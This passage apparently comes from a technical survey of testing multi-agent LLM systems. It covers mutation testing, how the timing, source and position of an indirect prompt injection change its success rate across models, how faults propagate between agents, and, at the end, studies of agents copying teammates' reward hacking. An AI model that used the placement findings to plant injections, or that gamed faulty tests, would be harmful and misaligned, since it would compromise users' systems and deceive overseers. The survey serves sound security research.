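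Stronger or additional operators could have imitated 32 of the other 95 faults, for example by swapping two arguments of the same type. Just and colleagues found no suitable operator for the remaining 63. In most of these, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm, and a small change to a correct program does not produce that kind of mistake.

They also generated about 35,000 test suites automatically. A suite that runs more code tends to find more faults and more mutants, so they counted only mutants in code that both suites in a comparison had run. For 182 of 194 faults, the suites that found the fault still had significantly higher mutation scores than those that missed it.

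This experiment did not control for the number of tests in a suite. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) compared suites of equal size and found only a weak correlation. It also found that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, which makes the score noisy. Even so, suites with the highest mutation scores found significantly more faults than random suites of the same size. Killing more mutants is therefore a reasonable way to improve a test suite, but a small difference between two scores is weak evidence that one suite is better.

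In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write over 100,000 tests for Java code. Models whose tests killed more mutants also found more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, but the correlation was weak among test suites from the same model. Unlike Papadakis and colleagues, they found that suite size made little difference.

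Zhao and colleagues add that mutation testing does not apply when the code under test may already contain the bug, because the method starts from tests that the original code passes. Mutation testing of agent workflows has the same limitation. If the original invoice workflow already lets the researcher make bank transfers, this counts as correct behaviour in the comparison, and no mutant will reveal the mistake.

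No comparable study links mutants of agent workflows to real agent failures. Bhardwaj proposes mutation operators for an agent's prompt, tools, model and context. However, the paper's proof that a high mutation score indicates good tests assumes the coupling effect.

The closest evidence is a small experiment in which Mohammadi let Qwen2.5 14B run the support desk itself. In 60 runs, the automatic checks found 13 failures, and in all of them the agent stopped too early. The same model, acting as the step-checking monitor, had flagged 44 of 50 injected early stops but flagged only 6 of these 13. In the 7 it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution, a pattern absent from the injected faults.

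## How the effect of an injected instruction depends on where it appears

Suppose a fraudster can hide one instruction in the material that the agents in the invoice example read. Where the instruction appears can mean its timing (how early in the run an agent reads it), its source (the supplier's web page, the invoice file or the address book) or its position within that source (the start, the middle or the end).

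The step at which an injected instruction appears, the source that contains it, and the agent that reads it usually change together. For example, the researcher agent reads the web page at step 2, and the payer agent reads the address book at step 5. If the instruction works more often in the web page, the cause could be the earlier step, the different source, or the different agent. To find out which, a tester has to change one and hold the other two constant.

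The tester also has to separate whether the agent read the instruction from whether it obeyed. The ordinary attack success rate counts every run with an injection, and the conditional attack success rate counts only exposed runs, so

attack success rate = share of runs exposed × conditional attack success rate

If the researcher opens a poisoned web page in 20 of 100 runs and the attack succeeds in 10 of those, the attack success rate is 10% and the conditional rate, which counts only the runs where the page was opened, is 50%. The 10% measures the danger to the system as people use it now. The 50% roughly estimates how often the attack would succeed if a new kind of task led the researcher to open the page every time.

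### Timing

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Mohammadreza Rashidi tested how the timing of an injected instruction affects the attack, using 20 office tasks such as finding and summarizing a financial report. Each task called for three tools in a set order. Rashidi added an attacker's instruction to the result of one of the first five tool calls, and counted the attack as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in an action the agent took. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and ran each task once per condition.

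| Tool result with the instruction | Successes in 20 runs | Exposed runs | Success rate in exposed runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 (60%) | 18 | 67% | 44–84% |
| Second | 4 (20%) | 7 | 57% | 25–84% |
| Third | 2 (10%) | 7 | 29% | 8–64% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 0% | 0–49% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0–79% |

Much of the fall in the second column came from runs that ended before the instruction arrived. For example, when asked about the week's meetings, the agent checked the calendar and answered without calling the contact lookup that carried the instruction. The agent read the instruction in 90% of runs when it was in the first tool result, but in only 35% when it was in the second. If the agent had still obeyed 67% of the instructions it read, the success rate would have fallen to 0.35 × 0.67, or 23%, which is close to the 20% that Rashidi observed. No task needed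 a fourth or fifth tool call, so the agent reached those results only when it made extra calls.

The conditional rate also fell over the first three results, from 67% (12 of 18 runs) to 29% (2 of 7), but with so few runs, chance could easily have produced this difference (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.18). Rashidi also inferred exposure from the number of tool calls, assuming that an agent that made at least three calls had read the third tool's result. In one of the two successes at the third result, the agent had called the third tool first, so it read the instruction at the start of its run, although the table counts this as a late injection.

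Counting only exposed runs also makes it hard to isolate the effect of depth, because the exposed runs at different depths come from different tasks. All four successes at the second result came from tasks the agent could not finish without that result. For instance, a file search returns only a list of files, so the agent has to open one before it can summarize anything. Rashidi suggests that harmless tool results build up a context in which a later instruction looks out of place, but acknowledges that the difference in tasks could produce the same pattern. A fairer test would use one task and add neutral tool results before the instruction.

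Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed none of the instructions at any depth. When the instruction was in the first result, Haiku called no tools in 9 of the 20 runs, so it never read the instruction. It obeyed in none of the other 11, whereas GPT-4o-mini obeyed in 12 of the 18 runs in which it read the instruction. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, which suggests Rashidi is wrong to argue that Haiku's rate would move towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if the tasks forced it to use tools. The results for later depths provide little evidence, because Haiku made more than two tool calls in only 6 of its 120 runs.

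Rashidi also varied the maximum number of turns, and the paper gives two incompatible results. According to the abstract, the attack's success rate was stable with limits of three, five and seven turns. The detailed results agree, with rates of 60%, 60% and 65% for injections in the first tool result. But in an overview of the experiments, Rashidi gives rates of 10%, 65% and 65% and concludes that a limit of three turns blocks the attack. The stable figures are more plausible, because a typical successful attack took only two steps.

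### Source

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, built longer tasks so that an agent would read many sources in one run. They joined two to five programming jobs into one project, or six to eight office jobs into one request, and also wrote tasks that involve four workplace applications. The study used 30 tasks, 36 sources and 24 attacker goals. They kept the injection's wording fixed while moving it from source to source, and a program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal. They counted only runs in which the injected text appeared word for word in what the agent retrieved.

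The table gives the conditional success rates for GPT-5.4 on the programming tasks. A README file explains a software project and a TODO file lists outstanding work.

| Attacker's goal | README | TODO | Code file | Data file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every file for later collection | 86% | 61% | 19% | 30% |
| Add code with a database security hole | 79% | 59% | 11% | 28% |
| Copy the system's account file | 17% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
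| Write a discriminatory selection rule | 0% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Add a command that wipes the disk | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Delete the account file | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow orders from a risky website | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On average, GPT-5.4 obeyed the instruction 2.6 times as often in the two documentation files as in code or data files. Nearly all of this difference comes from the top two goals. For the discriminatory rule, GPT-5.4 obeyed most often when the instruction was in a code file, perhaps because the goal was itself a piece of code.

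Guo and colleagues call this pattern the trust region effect, meaning that agents behave as if they trusted some parts of their environment more than others. They observed only behaviour, so "trust" describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. A simple explanation is that documentation normally contains instructions for whoever works on the project, while a column of temperatures does not. The user's request may also have contributed, because every programming task began by asking the agent to look through the project's files, including any documentation, "to understand the context". That request gives the agent some reason to take the README seriously, and the agent probably reads it before most of the code.

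Models differ in which sources they are most susceptible to. With office and travel tools, GPT-4o was most susceptible to web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to shared documents and calendar entries. Gemini also read different files in the programming tasks. It opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of its runs, compared with 77–88% for code and data files. When it opened the README or TODO files, it often obeyed the instruction there, although the number of such runs is small. An attack success rate calculated over all runs does not separate how often Gemini opened a file from how often it then obeyed the instruction.

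The effect of an injection can vary just as much between parts of one website. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked agents to assess a job candidate on a copy of LinkedIn. They hid persuasive text with a button or link in one of four places and counted the attack as successful if the agent clicked. Some user requests told the agent to check the profile's About section, while others mentioned only the profile. The rates cover three open models from 2025 and include all runs, whether or not the agent encountered the injected text.

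| Place | Request names the About section | Request names only the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's post in the feed | 1% | 4% |
| The candidate's post in the feed | 7% | 9% |
| Recommendations in the profile | 20% | 29% |
| About section of the profile | 59% | 52% |

The attack worked best where the agent expected to find its answer. When the request named the About section, success there rose slightly, from 52% to 59%, and fell everywhere else. The model-by-model figures in the appendix do not match these averages, so the ranking of locations is more reliable than the exact rates. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception to the ranking: when the request did not name a section, injections in the recommendations were more effective than those in the About section.

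In the invoice example, the payer checks the address book to find an account number. If these results carry over, a false instruction about accounts is more dangerous there than on a page of company news, provided the attacker can write to the address book.

A language model's judgement of which source is most dangerous cannot replace a short round of measurements. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to make this judgement. On the office and travel tasks, its first choice led to a successful attack in 42% of cases, compared with 53% for a fixed ranking based on earlier results. The two methods were about equal on the programming tasks, and GPT-5.4 did better on the workplace tasks for some numbers of attempts.

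### Position within a source

Guo and colleagues placed each instruction at the start, in the middle or at the end of its source. These are the conditional success rates:

| Tasks | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Workplace applications | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Office and travel tools | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

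The injected instruction was most effective at the end in all three groups, but for the programming tasks the end beat the start by only 0.4 percentage points. The advantage was clearest for GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, at almost 12 points.

In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in tool results with several text fields, such as a record with a title, a description and a comment. Instructions in later fields succeeded more often. They also found that attacks succeeded much more often when a tool returned free text than when it returned the same content in JSON or YAML, which label each field. A label makes a poisoned comment easier to recognize as a comment. Testers who convert a tool's results into plain text before injecting an instruction may therefore get a higher success rate than they would with the tool's original format.

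Injected instructions probably work better at the end of a tool result because the end is closest to the agent's next output. An agent usually chooses its next action right after reading a result, so even an instruction at step 2 is recent when the agent first has a chance to obey it. Tool results late in a run are therefore not necessarily more dangerous than early ones.

### Whether early instructions work better

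The studies seem to disagree about whether the timing of an injected instruction affects its success. Mou and colleagues tested timing on tasks that take about 16 steps on average. They kept the style of attack fixed and put the instruction in the earliest suitable place the agent would read, the second earliest, or a random one. Earlier instructions succeeded more often, as in Rashidi's experiment. Guo and colleagues, however, found that timing hardly mattered.

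To separate timing from source, Guo and colleagues took one task that involves four applications: GitHub, Slack, Confluence and Jira. They rewrote the request so that the agent would read the applications in each of the 24 possible orders, with each application coming first in six orders, second in six, and so on. They tested every order with each combination of four sources, five attacker's goals and three positions, for a total of 24 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 1,440 runs.

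| | Conditional success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Read first | 6.8% | 4.4–10.4% |
| Read second | 3.5% | 1.9–6.2% |
| Read third | 5.4% | 3.4–8.7% |
| Read last | 4.9% | 3.0–7.9% |

This is the best design of the three because every source appears equally often at every position in the order. Its weakness is that GPT-5.4 rarely obeyed the instruction at any position. It obeyed almost twice as often when the instruction was in the source it read first as when it was in the source it read second, but this difference may be due to chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 700 exposed runs per position, and the experiment had at most 360. The result rules out a large effect in percentage points for this task and model, but not a twofold difference in risk.

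The same runs only modestly support the claim that the source matters more than the reading order. The rates by source were 6.9% for Slack, 5.8% for GitHub, 4.1% for Confluence and 1.4% for Jira. These rates vary more than the rates by reading order, but the intervals overlap in both cases.

Differing exposure explains most of the fall that Rashidi measured and could explain part of the ToolHazard result. Mou and colleagues kept only injection points that the agent reached in clean runs, which makes exposure likely, but an agent can take another route or stop early in the attacked run. They did not report the success rate for only the runs in which the agent read the injection. If agents obeyed 60% of the instructions they read, regardless of timing, and read 95% of the early ones but only 70% of the late ones, the attack success rates would be 57% and 42%, a 15-point gap due entirely to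 exposure.

Other features of ToolHazard also favour early instructions. The attacker changes a stored record instead of a single tool result, so an agent that reads the record early may read it again later. An early instruction leaves the agent more steps to carry it out, and Mou and colleagues judge success by the final state of the environment. Finally, the first record an agent reads is a different source from the ones it reads later, so timing and source changed together.

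Early instructions seem to be more dangerous overall, mainly because more runs reach them. It is unclear whether an agent that has read an instruction is more likely to obey it early in the run. Guo and colleagues found that agents obeyed instructions they had read more often on short programming tasks (24%) than on long ones (11%), which would fit the idea that a longer context dilutes an instruction. But the short and long groups differed in the number and mix of jobs, so this comparison has the same weakness as Rashidi's.

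### Rates for current models

Guo and colleagues tested eight models with the same fixed wording. The table shows their conditional success rates, averaged over all sources and positions.

| Model | Programming | Workplace applications | Office and travel tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
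| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 43.6% |

Whether a model obeys an injected instruction depends heavily on the kind of task. GPT-5-mini never obeyed the instruction in the last column but obeyed it in about a fifth of exposed runs in the other columns. On a benchmark limited to office and travel tools, it would have appeared as safe as Claude Opus 5.

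A rate near zero here is weak evidence of safety, as with the fixed instructions in AgentCheck. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write and place injections. It succeeded in a third of its tests against GPT-5.4, while three standard wordings always failed. In ToolHazard, Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out between 4% and 63% of the attacker's goals, depending on which of six styles the attacker used.

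AI companies publish injection results in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use safety tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Both can be true, since a model can improve on one test and get worse on another. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next system card, resistance to indirect injection then improved.

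For coding agents, Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the same system card as Simula, reports attack success rates of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker adjusted them to the model, with 200 attempts per scenario. The risk these rates imply depends on whether they refer to single attempts or whole scenarios. If each attempt independently had a 0.41% chance of success, at least one of 200 would succeed 56% of the time.

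In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but attacks through tools and external content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A single low figure for "prompt injection" may therefore reflect only attacks typed into the chat, not those in the web pages and files that an agent reads. The models in these comparisons are also no longer the newest, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

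### What a single fixed position misses

Many benchmarks put every injection in the same place. InjecAgent, an older benchmark, always uses the first tool result, as Rashidi points out. This makes models easy to compare, but only for that place. If a benchmark hid the request for insecure code in code files, GPT-5.4 would obey in 11% of exposed runs, but an attacker who could put the same request in the README would succeed in 79%. A benchmark that used only the README would miss the risk from the discriminatory rule, which never succeeded there but succeeded in 10% of exposed runs in code files.

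An injected instruction can fail in one place even if the agent did not recognize it as an attack. Guo and colleagues sorted the failed injections on office and travel tasks by what the agent did after reading them. GPT-4o ignored 81%, explicitly refused under 1%, and tried to obey the remaining 18% but did not achieve the attacker's goal. GPT-5.4 ignored 67% and refused 33%. An agent that ignores an instruction in a data file may find it irrelevant there, and the same words may work in a file that normally contains instructions. A refusal is better evidence that the agent would resist the instruction elsewhere.

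A fixed injection position can also make a weak defence look effective. Rashidi suggests cleaning only the first tool result, because 12 of the 18 successes occurred there. That share depends on the injections being spread evenly over five places. An attacker who knew about the defence would inject into the second tool result, where the attack succeeded in three of the four file tasks. Rashidi acknowledges that such an attacker would defeat the defence.

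The effect of an instruction at a given position can also depend on its wording. With the instruction in the first tool result, GPT-4o-mini followed a plain request in 5 of 20 runs and a text that assigned it a new role in 15 of 20. Rashidi calls the differences between wordings insignificant, but compared each one only with a wording that claimed authority. Comparing the plain request directly with the role assignment gives p = 0.004. A tester who measures the effect of position with only one wording cannot assume that the effect will be the same for other wordings.

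In the invoice example, a small experiment could separate the three meanings of "where". The user asks the researcher to read either the supplier's page or the invoice file first, and the tester hides the same instruction at the start or end of one of them. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. Collecting 20 exposed runs per condition would take 160 runs, plus replacements for runs in which the researcher never opened the poisoned source. The source matters if the page is more dangerous in both reading orders, and timing matters if whichever source is read first is more dangerous. The tester should report exposure and the conditional rate separately for each condition.

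## How a fault spreads from the injected step to the final output

When the researcher in the invoice example copies a false total into its summary, no wrong payment has been made yet. The payer still has to accept the total, and the bank has to carry out the payment. A tester who records only the final payment cannot tell which of these steps stopped the fault or let it through.

Along a single route, the earlier product of exposure, adoption and outcome gains one factor for each further agent:

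P(changed output) = P(exposure) × P(first agent adopts, given exposure) × P(next agent adopts, given that the previous one did) × … × P(output changes, given that the last agent adopts)

Take again the 100 hypothetical runs with a falsified invoice, 12 of which ended in a wrong payment. The other 88 might have escaped it like this:

| Link | Runs left | Share that passed | What stopped the others |
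|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher opens the invoice file | 90 | 90% | It relied on the supplier's page |
| Researcher puts the false total in its summary | 30 | 33% | It added up the items itself |
| Payer tries to pay the false total | 15 | 50% | It compared the total with an earlier order |
| Bank carries out the payment | 12 | 80% | The payment exceeded a limit |

Most of the masking happens at the researcher. If the company switched to a cheaper researcher that copied every total without adding up the items, and the rates at later steps stayed the same, wrong payments would rise from 12 to 36 in 100.

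The simple product no longer holds when a fault can reach a step by more than one route. Suppose the payer reads both the summary and the invoice file, and each alone would lead it to adopt the false total half the time. If their effects were independent, the payer would adopt the false total in 1 − 0.5², or 75%, of cases. The true figure is probably higher, because the two sources agree.

### How much clean runs differ from each other

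A comparison with a clean run shows the effect of a fault only if the tester knows how much two clean runs differ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs of the same configuration. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always pick its most likely next token, did not remove the variation.

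The runs diverged almost at once. For one agent, the median pair differed by the fifth token at the normal temperature and by the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair, the runs were identical for 93 tokens, and then the agent planned to "search for" a piece of code in the first run and to "check" the source code in the second. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole folder and solved the task. If a tester had injected a harmless fault into the first run and compared the two, they would have blamed the fault for the failure.

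An unchanged verdict on an agent's work can also hide differences in what the agent did. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) describes repeated identical runs of clinical agents. In 38 groups of runs, the agent's medical orders for the same patient varied but the verdict did not, and in 36 of these groups every run failed. A fault that replaced one wrong order with another would not have changed the success rate.

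Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many times each agent must run the 500 tasks to detect a given difference in success rate. With typical variation, a 10-point difference takes one run, a 2-point difference takes 9 and a 1-point difference takes 36. Large effects on the success rate are easy to confirm, but weak faults and small changes in the trace need many more baseline runs.

Testers can avoid some of the variation between clean runs. The simulated tools in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between clean runs comes from the model. *SSCBench* (2026) injects faults only into tasks that the agent has first solved without one, but a single success may be luck, so testers still need to compare pairs of clean runs to get a baseline.

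### Measuring how far two traces diverge

In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) altered the data a team of agents extracted from spreadsheets, documents, images and recordings, for example by swapping columns or changing numbers. They compared 614 runs with altered data to clean runs on 32 tasks.

They first reduce every event in a trace to a signature, such as which agent acted, which tool it called and whether the call succeeded. The distance between two traces is then

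distance = fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other ÷ length of the longer sequence

In the invoice example, a clean run has six events, or seven if the researcher reads a second page. One insertion turns the first sequence into the second, so the distance between them is 1/7, or 0.14. If a false total passes through the summary unnoticed and the payer sends €8,400, the run has the same six events as a clean one. The wrong payment therefore gets a distance of 0, which is lower than the distance for harmlessly reading a second page.

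Mazhar and colleagues found plenty of both:

| | Same answer as the clean run | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearly the same trace** | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| **Different trace** | 40.3% | 39.9% |

In one run, a watermark on an image led the agents to leave entries out of a list of fractions, which changed the answer even though they called the same tools in the same order as in the clean run. In another, stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells increased the work from three steps to nine, but the answer stayed the same. Token use is also a poor sign that an answer has changed. Runs whose answers changed but whose traces did not used about as many tokens as clean runs, while runs that took a detour and reached the same answer used a median of 1.5 times as many.

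Some of the 40.3% would probably have taken a different route even without a fault. Mazhar and colleagues repeated clean runs of 20 tasks five times. The median distance between runs was 0 and the mean was 0.05, but the spread they report implies that a quarter of the pairs were about 0.12 or more apart. A tester could count a trace as changed only if it is further from a clean run than, say, 95% of clean pairs are from each other.

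A run also counts as recovered if it gives the same answer as its paired clean run, even if that answer is wrong. Only 23.8% of the cheapest runs and 16.3% of the most expensive ones gave a correct answer, which means many of the "recoveries" probably reproduced a mistake.

The first event where two signatures differ helps locate the effect of a fault. Mazhar and colleagues associate a difference in the first tenth of the trace with trouble reading the file, and one after the first 30% with later reasoning or calculation. The effect may become visible well after the fault entered. For example, a false total in the invoice file at step 3 may not change the route until the payer questions it at step 5.

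### Following the altered content

When a false total leaves the route unchanged, the tester has to trace the total through later messages to catch it. Searching for "8,400" finds exact copies, but it can miss places where an agent has reworded the figure or drawn a conclusion from it.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion would not hold without it. Suppose the false claim is that the amount due is €8,400. A payer agent that asks for approval "because the amount is above my limit" relies on that figure without repeating it. If the agent instead writes "€8,400 looks wrong", it has not adopted the claim, even though it repeats the number.

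Software can do much of the work of tracing how a fault spreads. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for altered content by its meaning and its influence on later actions. In 400 test scenarios, it missed 13 cases of spreading and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, which treats a path from the source to a later action as strong evidence of spreading, missed 92 cases and raised 106 false alarms.

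In three of the cases NeuroTaint missed, the content changed what the agent did but left hardly any trace in the action itself. For example, a false note that the address book is out of date could lead the payer to skip the lookup and pay the account on the invoice, but nothing in the bank transfer would come from the note. The tester can still find the effect by restarting from the same saved state with and without the note and comparing how often the payer skips the lookup.

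The source of a statement and its truth also need separate checks. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compares tracing the source of each memory entry with grading whether the entry asserts something false. For Llama agents, tracing missed 1,524 false assertions. For a family of closed models, it correctly flagged 405 false assertions but also flagged 839 entries that asserted nothing false, such as hedged remarks that cited a false source. Tracing alone would penalize an agent for writing that a source is doubtful.

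A language model can judge the whole run instead, but it may report an effect where there is none. Mazumder and Lia report that their judge labelled the fault as propagated in 52% of runs on average, although the agents in AgentCheck passed 77% of scenarios. They treat the 52% as an upper bound.

### Damaged and missing messages

*When Messages Go Wrong* is the largest of these studies of how faults spread between agents. For every fault, Zhou and colleagues recorded separately whether the altered message arrived, whether it changed a later step, and whether the task failed.

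Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 89.4% had a recorded consequence in a later step, and 80.2% ended in task failure. Another 1,457 runs succeeded despite a consequence, which is 10.3% of the runs that had one. These figures fit the chain closely:

0.894 × 0.897 = 0.802

The product accounts for the whole failure rate, so runs without a recorded consequence almost never failed. Either the tracing missed very little, or the two measures overlap. Some overlap seems likely when a message is missing, because Zhou and colleagues then record the action that could not be completed, which is close to recording the failure itself.

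In a separate set of 3,600 runs with faults in the underlying network, 36.0% showed no symptom in the messages the agents used.

Among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 1,722, or 20.7%, were silent. The rate depended on the type of fault:

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence corrupted | 26.3% |
| Old message sent again | 10.0% |
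| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

An agent that never receives an expected message has to stop or time out, but an agent that receives half a message can continue with what it has. The overall 20.7% is not an estimate for agents in general, because it reflects the mix of faults that Zhou and colleagues chose, and about a third of all the failures lacked complete records.

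Some of these numbers are also higher because the definition of failure is strict. In one run, a message was missing three evidence fields, and the agent that should have rejected it let it through. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the required evidence was missing. This rule makes sense for paying invoices, but fewer runs would count as failures if only the final answer mattered.

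### A lost tool result and a lost handoff

Zhou and colleagues connected their agents in three ways. In the Sequential workflow, a worker's evidence passes through a verifier to the agent that decides. In the Hierarchical workflow, a supervisor gives the worker its task and judges the evidence. The Flat workflow is like the Sequential one, except that the worker's evidence also goes directly to the deciding agent.

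The website administration tasks show how much the place of a loss can matter. These are the success rates after a message disappeared, for tasks that the agents solved in clean runs:

| Model | Sequential, tool result lost | Sequential, final handoff lost | Flat, tool result lost | Flat, final handoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.2% | 0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.9% | 0% | 78.6% | 96.4% |
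| Qwen3.8-27B | 35.4% | 0% | 34.7% | 100% |

The Hierarchical workflow did about as well as the Sequential one after a lost tool result, and it also scored 0% after a lost handoff.

Agents call tools in a loop in these tasks, so an agent that misses a result can often fetch the information again. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 DeepSeek runs in the Sequential and Hierarchical workflows in which a tool result was lost. The agents received another table of data in 82 of the runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. In the 110 matching runs with the fault at the final handoff, the loop had already ended, and no agent called a tool again.

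The lateness of the handoff therefore doesn't explain why losing it is so harmful. In the tasks based on Reddit, software repair and office work, the agents never fetched lost information again at any stage, and every run that lost a request or a tool result failed. In the invoice example, a payer that misses the address book's reply can repeat the lookup. If the researcher's summary is lost, the payer can recover only if the company lets it read the invoice or question the researcher.

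### What the second path adds

Across all faults, the Flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for Sequential and 3.2% for Hierarchical. Much of this advantage follows from the design, because the interceptor damages the evidence on its way to the verifier, while the second path carries the evidence as it was before interception. When the handoff is lost, the experiment compares a deciding agent that has the evidence with one that does not.

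The second path raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points when the handoff was lost, but by less than 0.7 points when the fault came before the paths split. Five of the six faults in the main experiment were at the handoff. If lost messages had been spread evenly over the three injection points, the average advantage would have been about 22 points.

In a small follow-up test, all 18 Flat runs succeeded when the fault hit only the first handoff, and none of 18 succeeded when it hit every evidence path. The 53.0% therefore measures how much an undamaged copy helps when the other copy is damaged. An attacker who alters the invoice file before the researcher reads it leaves no undamaged copy on either path.

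Even an undamaged copy of the evidence did not always help. On the software repair tasks, every Flat run with a partial handoff failed, perhaps because of the strict evidence rule, even though the second path carried the complete evidence. Only 3.1% of runs with corrupted evidence failed on the same tasks.

A second path can also hide errors that a tester would want to know about. In another follow-up, all the Flat runs succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence. In the main experiment, 51.6% of the Flat workflow's remaining failures were silent, compared with about 18% in the other two, because the second path had mostly removed the easily noticed failures.

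Fetching the information again fixes bad content better than resending the same content. Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection on 106 failures. Resending lost requests and suppressing duplicates repaired 67.9% of them, and checking the evidence and refetching it if it looked wrong repaired the remaining 32.1%. In a separate comparison, switching to another model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs.

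### Larger groups of agents

In a group that discusses a problem over several rounds, an agent can hear the same false claim from many others. Xie and colleagues model this with the probability sᵢ that agent i holds the claim:

sᵢ(next round) = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)]

The product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. β is the chance that one such agent passes the claim on in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. If β is 0.37, an agent that reads one believer adopts the claim 37% of the time, and an agent that reads three adopts it 75% of the time (1 − 0.63³).

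They fitted the model to experiments with four layouts:

| Layout | β | δ | Agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with one central agent | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain of layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Mesh, with no centre | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The claim reached most agents in every layout, and agents rarely dropped it. But β varies too much between layouts to be a fixed property of the agents, so a tester can't assume that a value measured in one system will hold in another.

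Xie and colleagues use the same model to derive a rule that a rare claim will become more common if βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the network. If every agent reads k others, ρ equals k. In a workflow that runs only one way, like the invoice example, ρ is 0, so the rule predicts that a false total won't become more common, but a single one can still cause a wrong payment. The rule is therefore useful for groups of agents that talk back and forth, but not as a safety check for a pipeline.

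In a star network, the central agent can spread its answers, right or wrong, more easily than an agent at the edge. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* reports tests with one sound agent and six "malicious" ones. On safety questions, the share of agents with an acceptable answer rose from 34% to 94% when the sound agent was in the centre, and from 23% to 34% when it was at the edge.

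These results show how a good answer spreads more than how an attack does. The malicious agents mostly just used a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the sound agent used GPT-4o-mini. There were only ten questions, chosen because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. The paper also argues that language models tolerate faults better than conventional agents, but its main comparison includes two faulty agents in the conventional groups and six among the language models.

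### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can pick up bad behaviour without being told to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fool the test, but an honest agent could fail it or report the faulty test. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

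In live teams running the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap probably overstates the effect of seeing the cheat, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat will lead others to cheat too. Vaid made a fairer comparison by planting the records. Without a cheat in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, and with a single accepted one, 96% did. The same change took GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra went from 17% to 58%.

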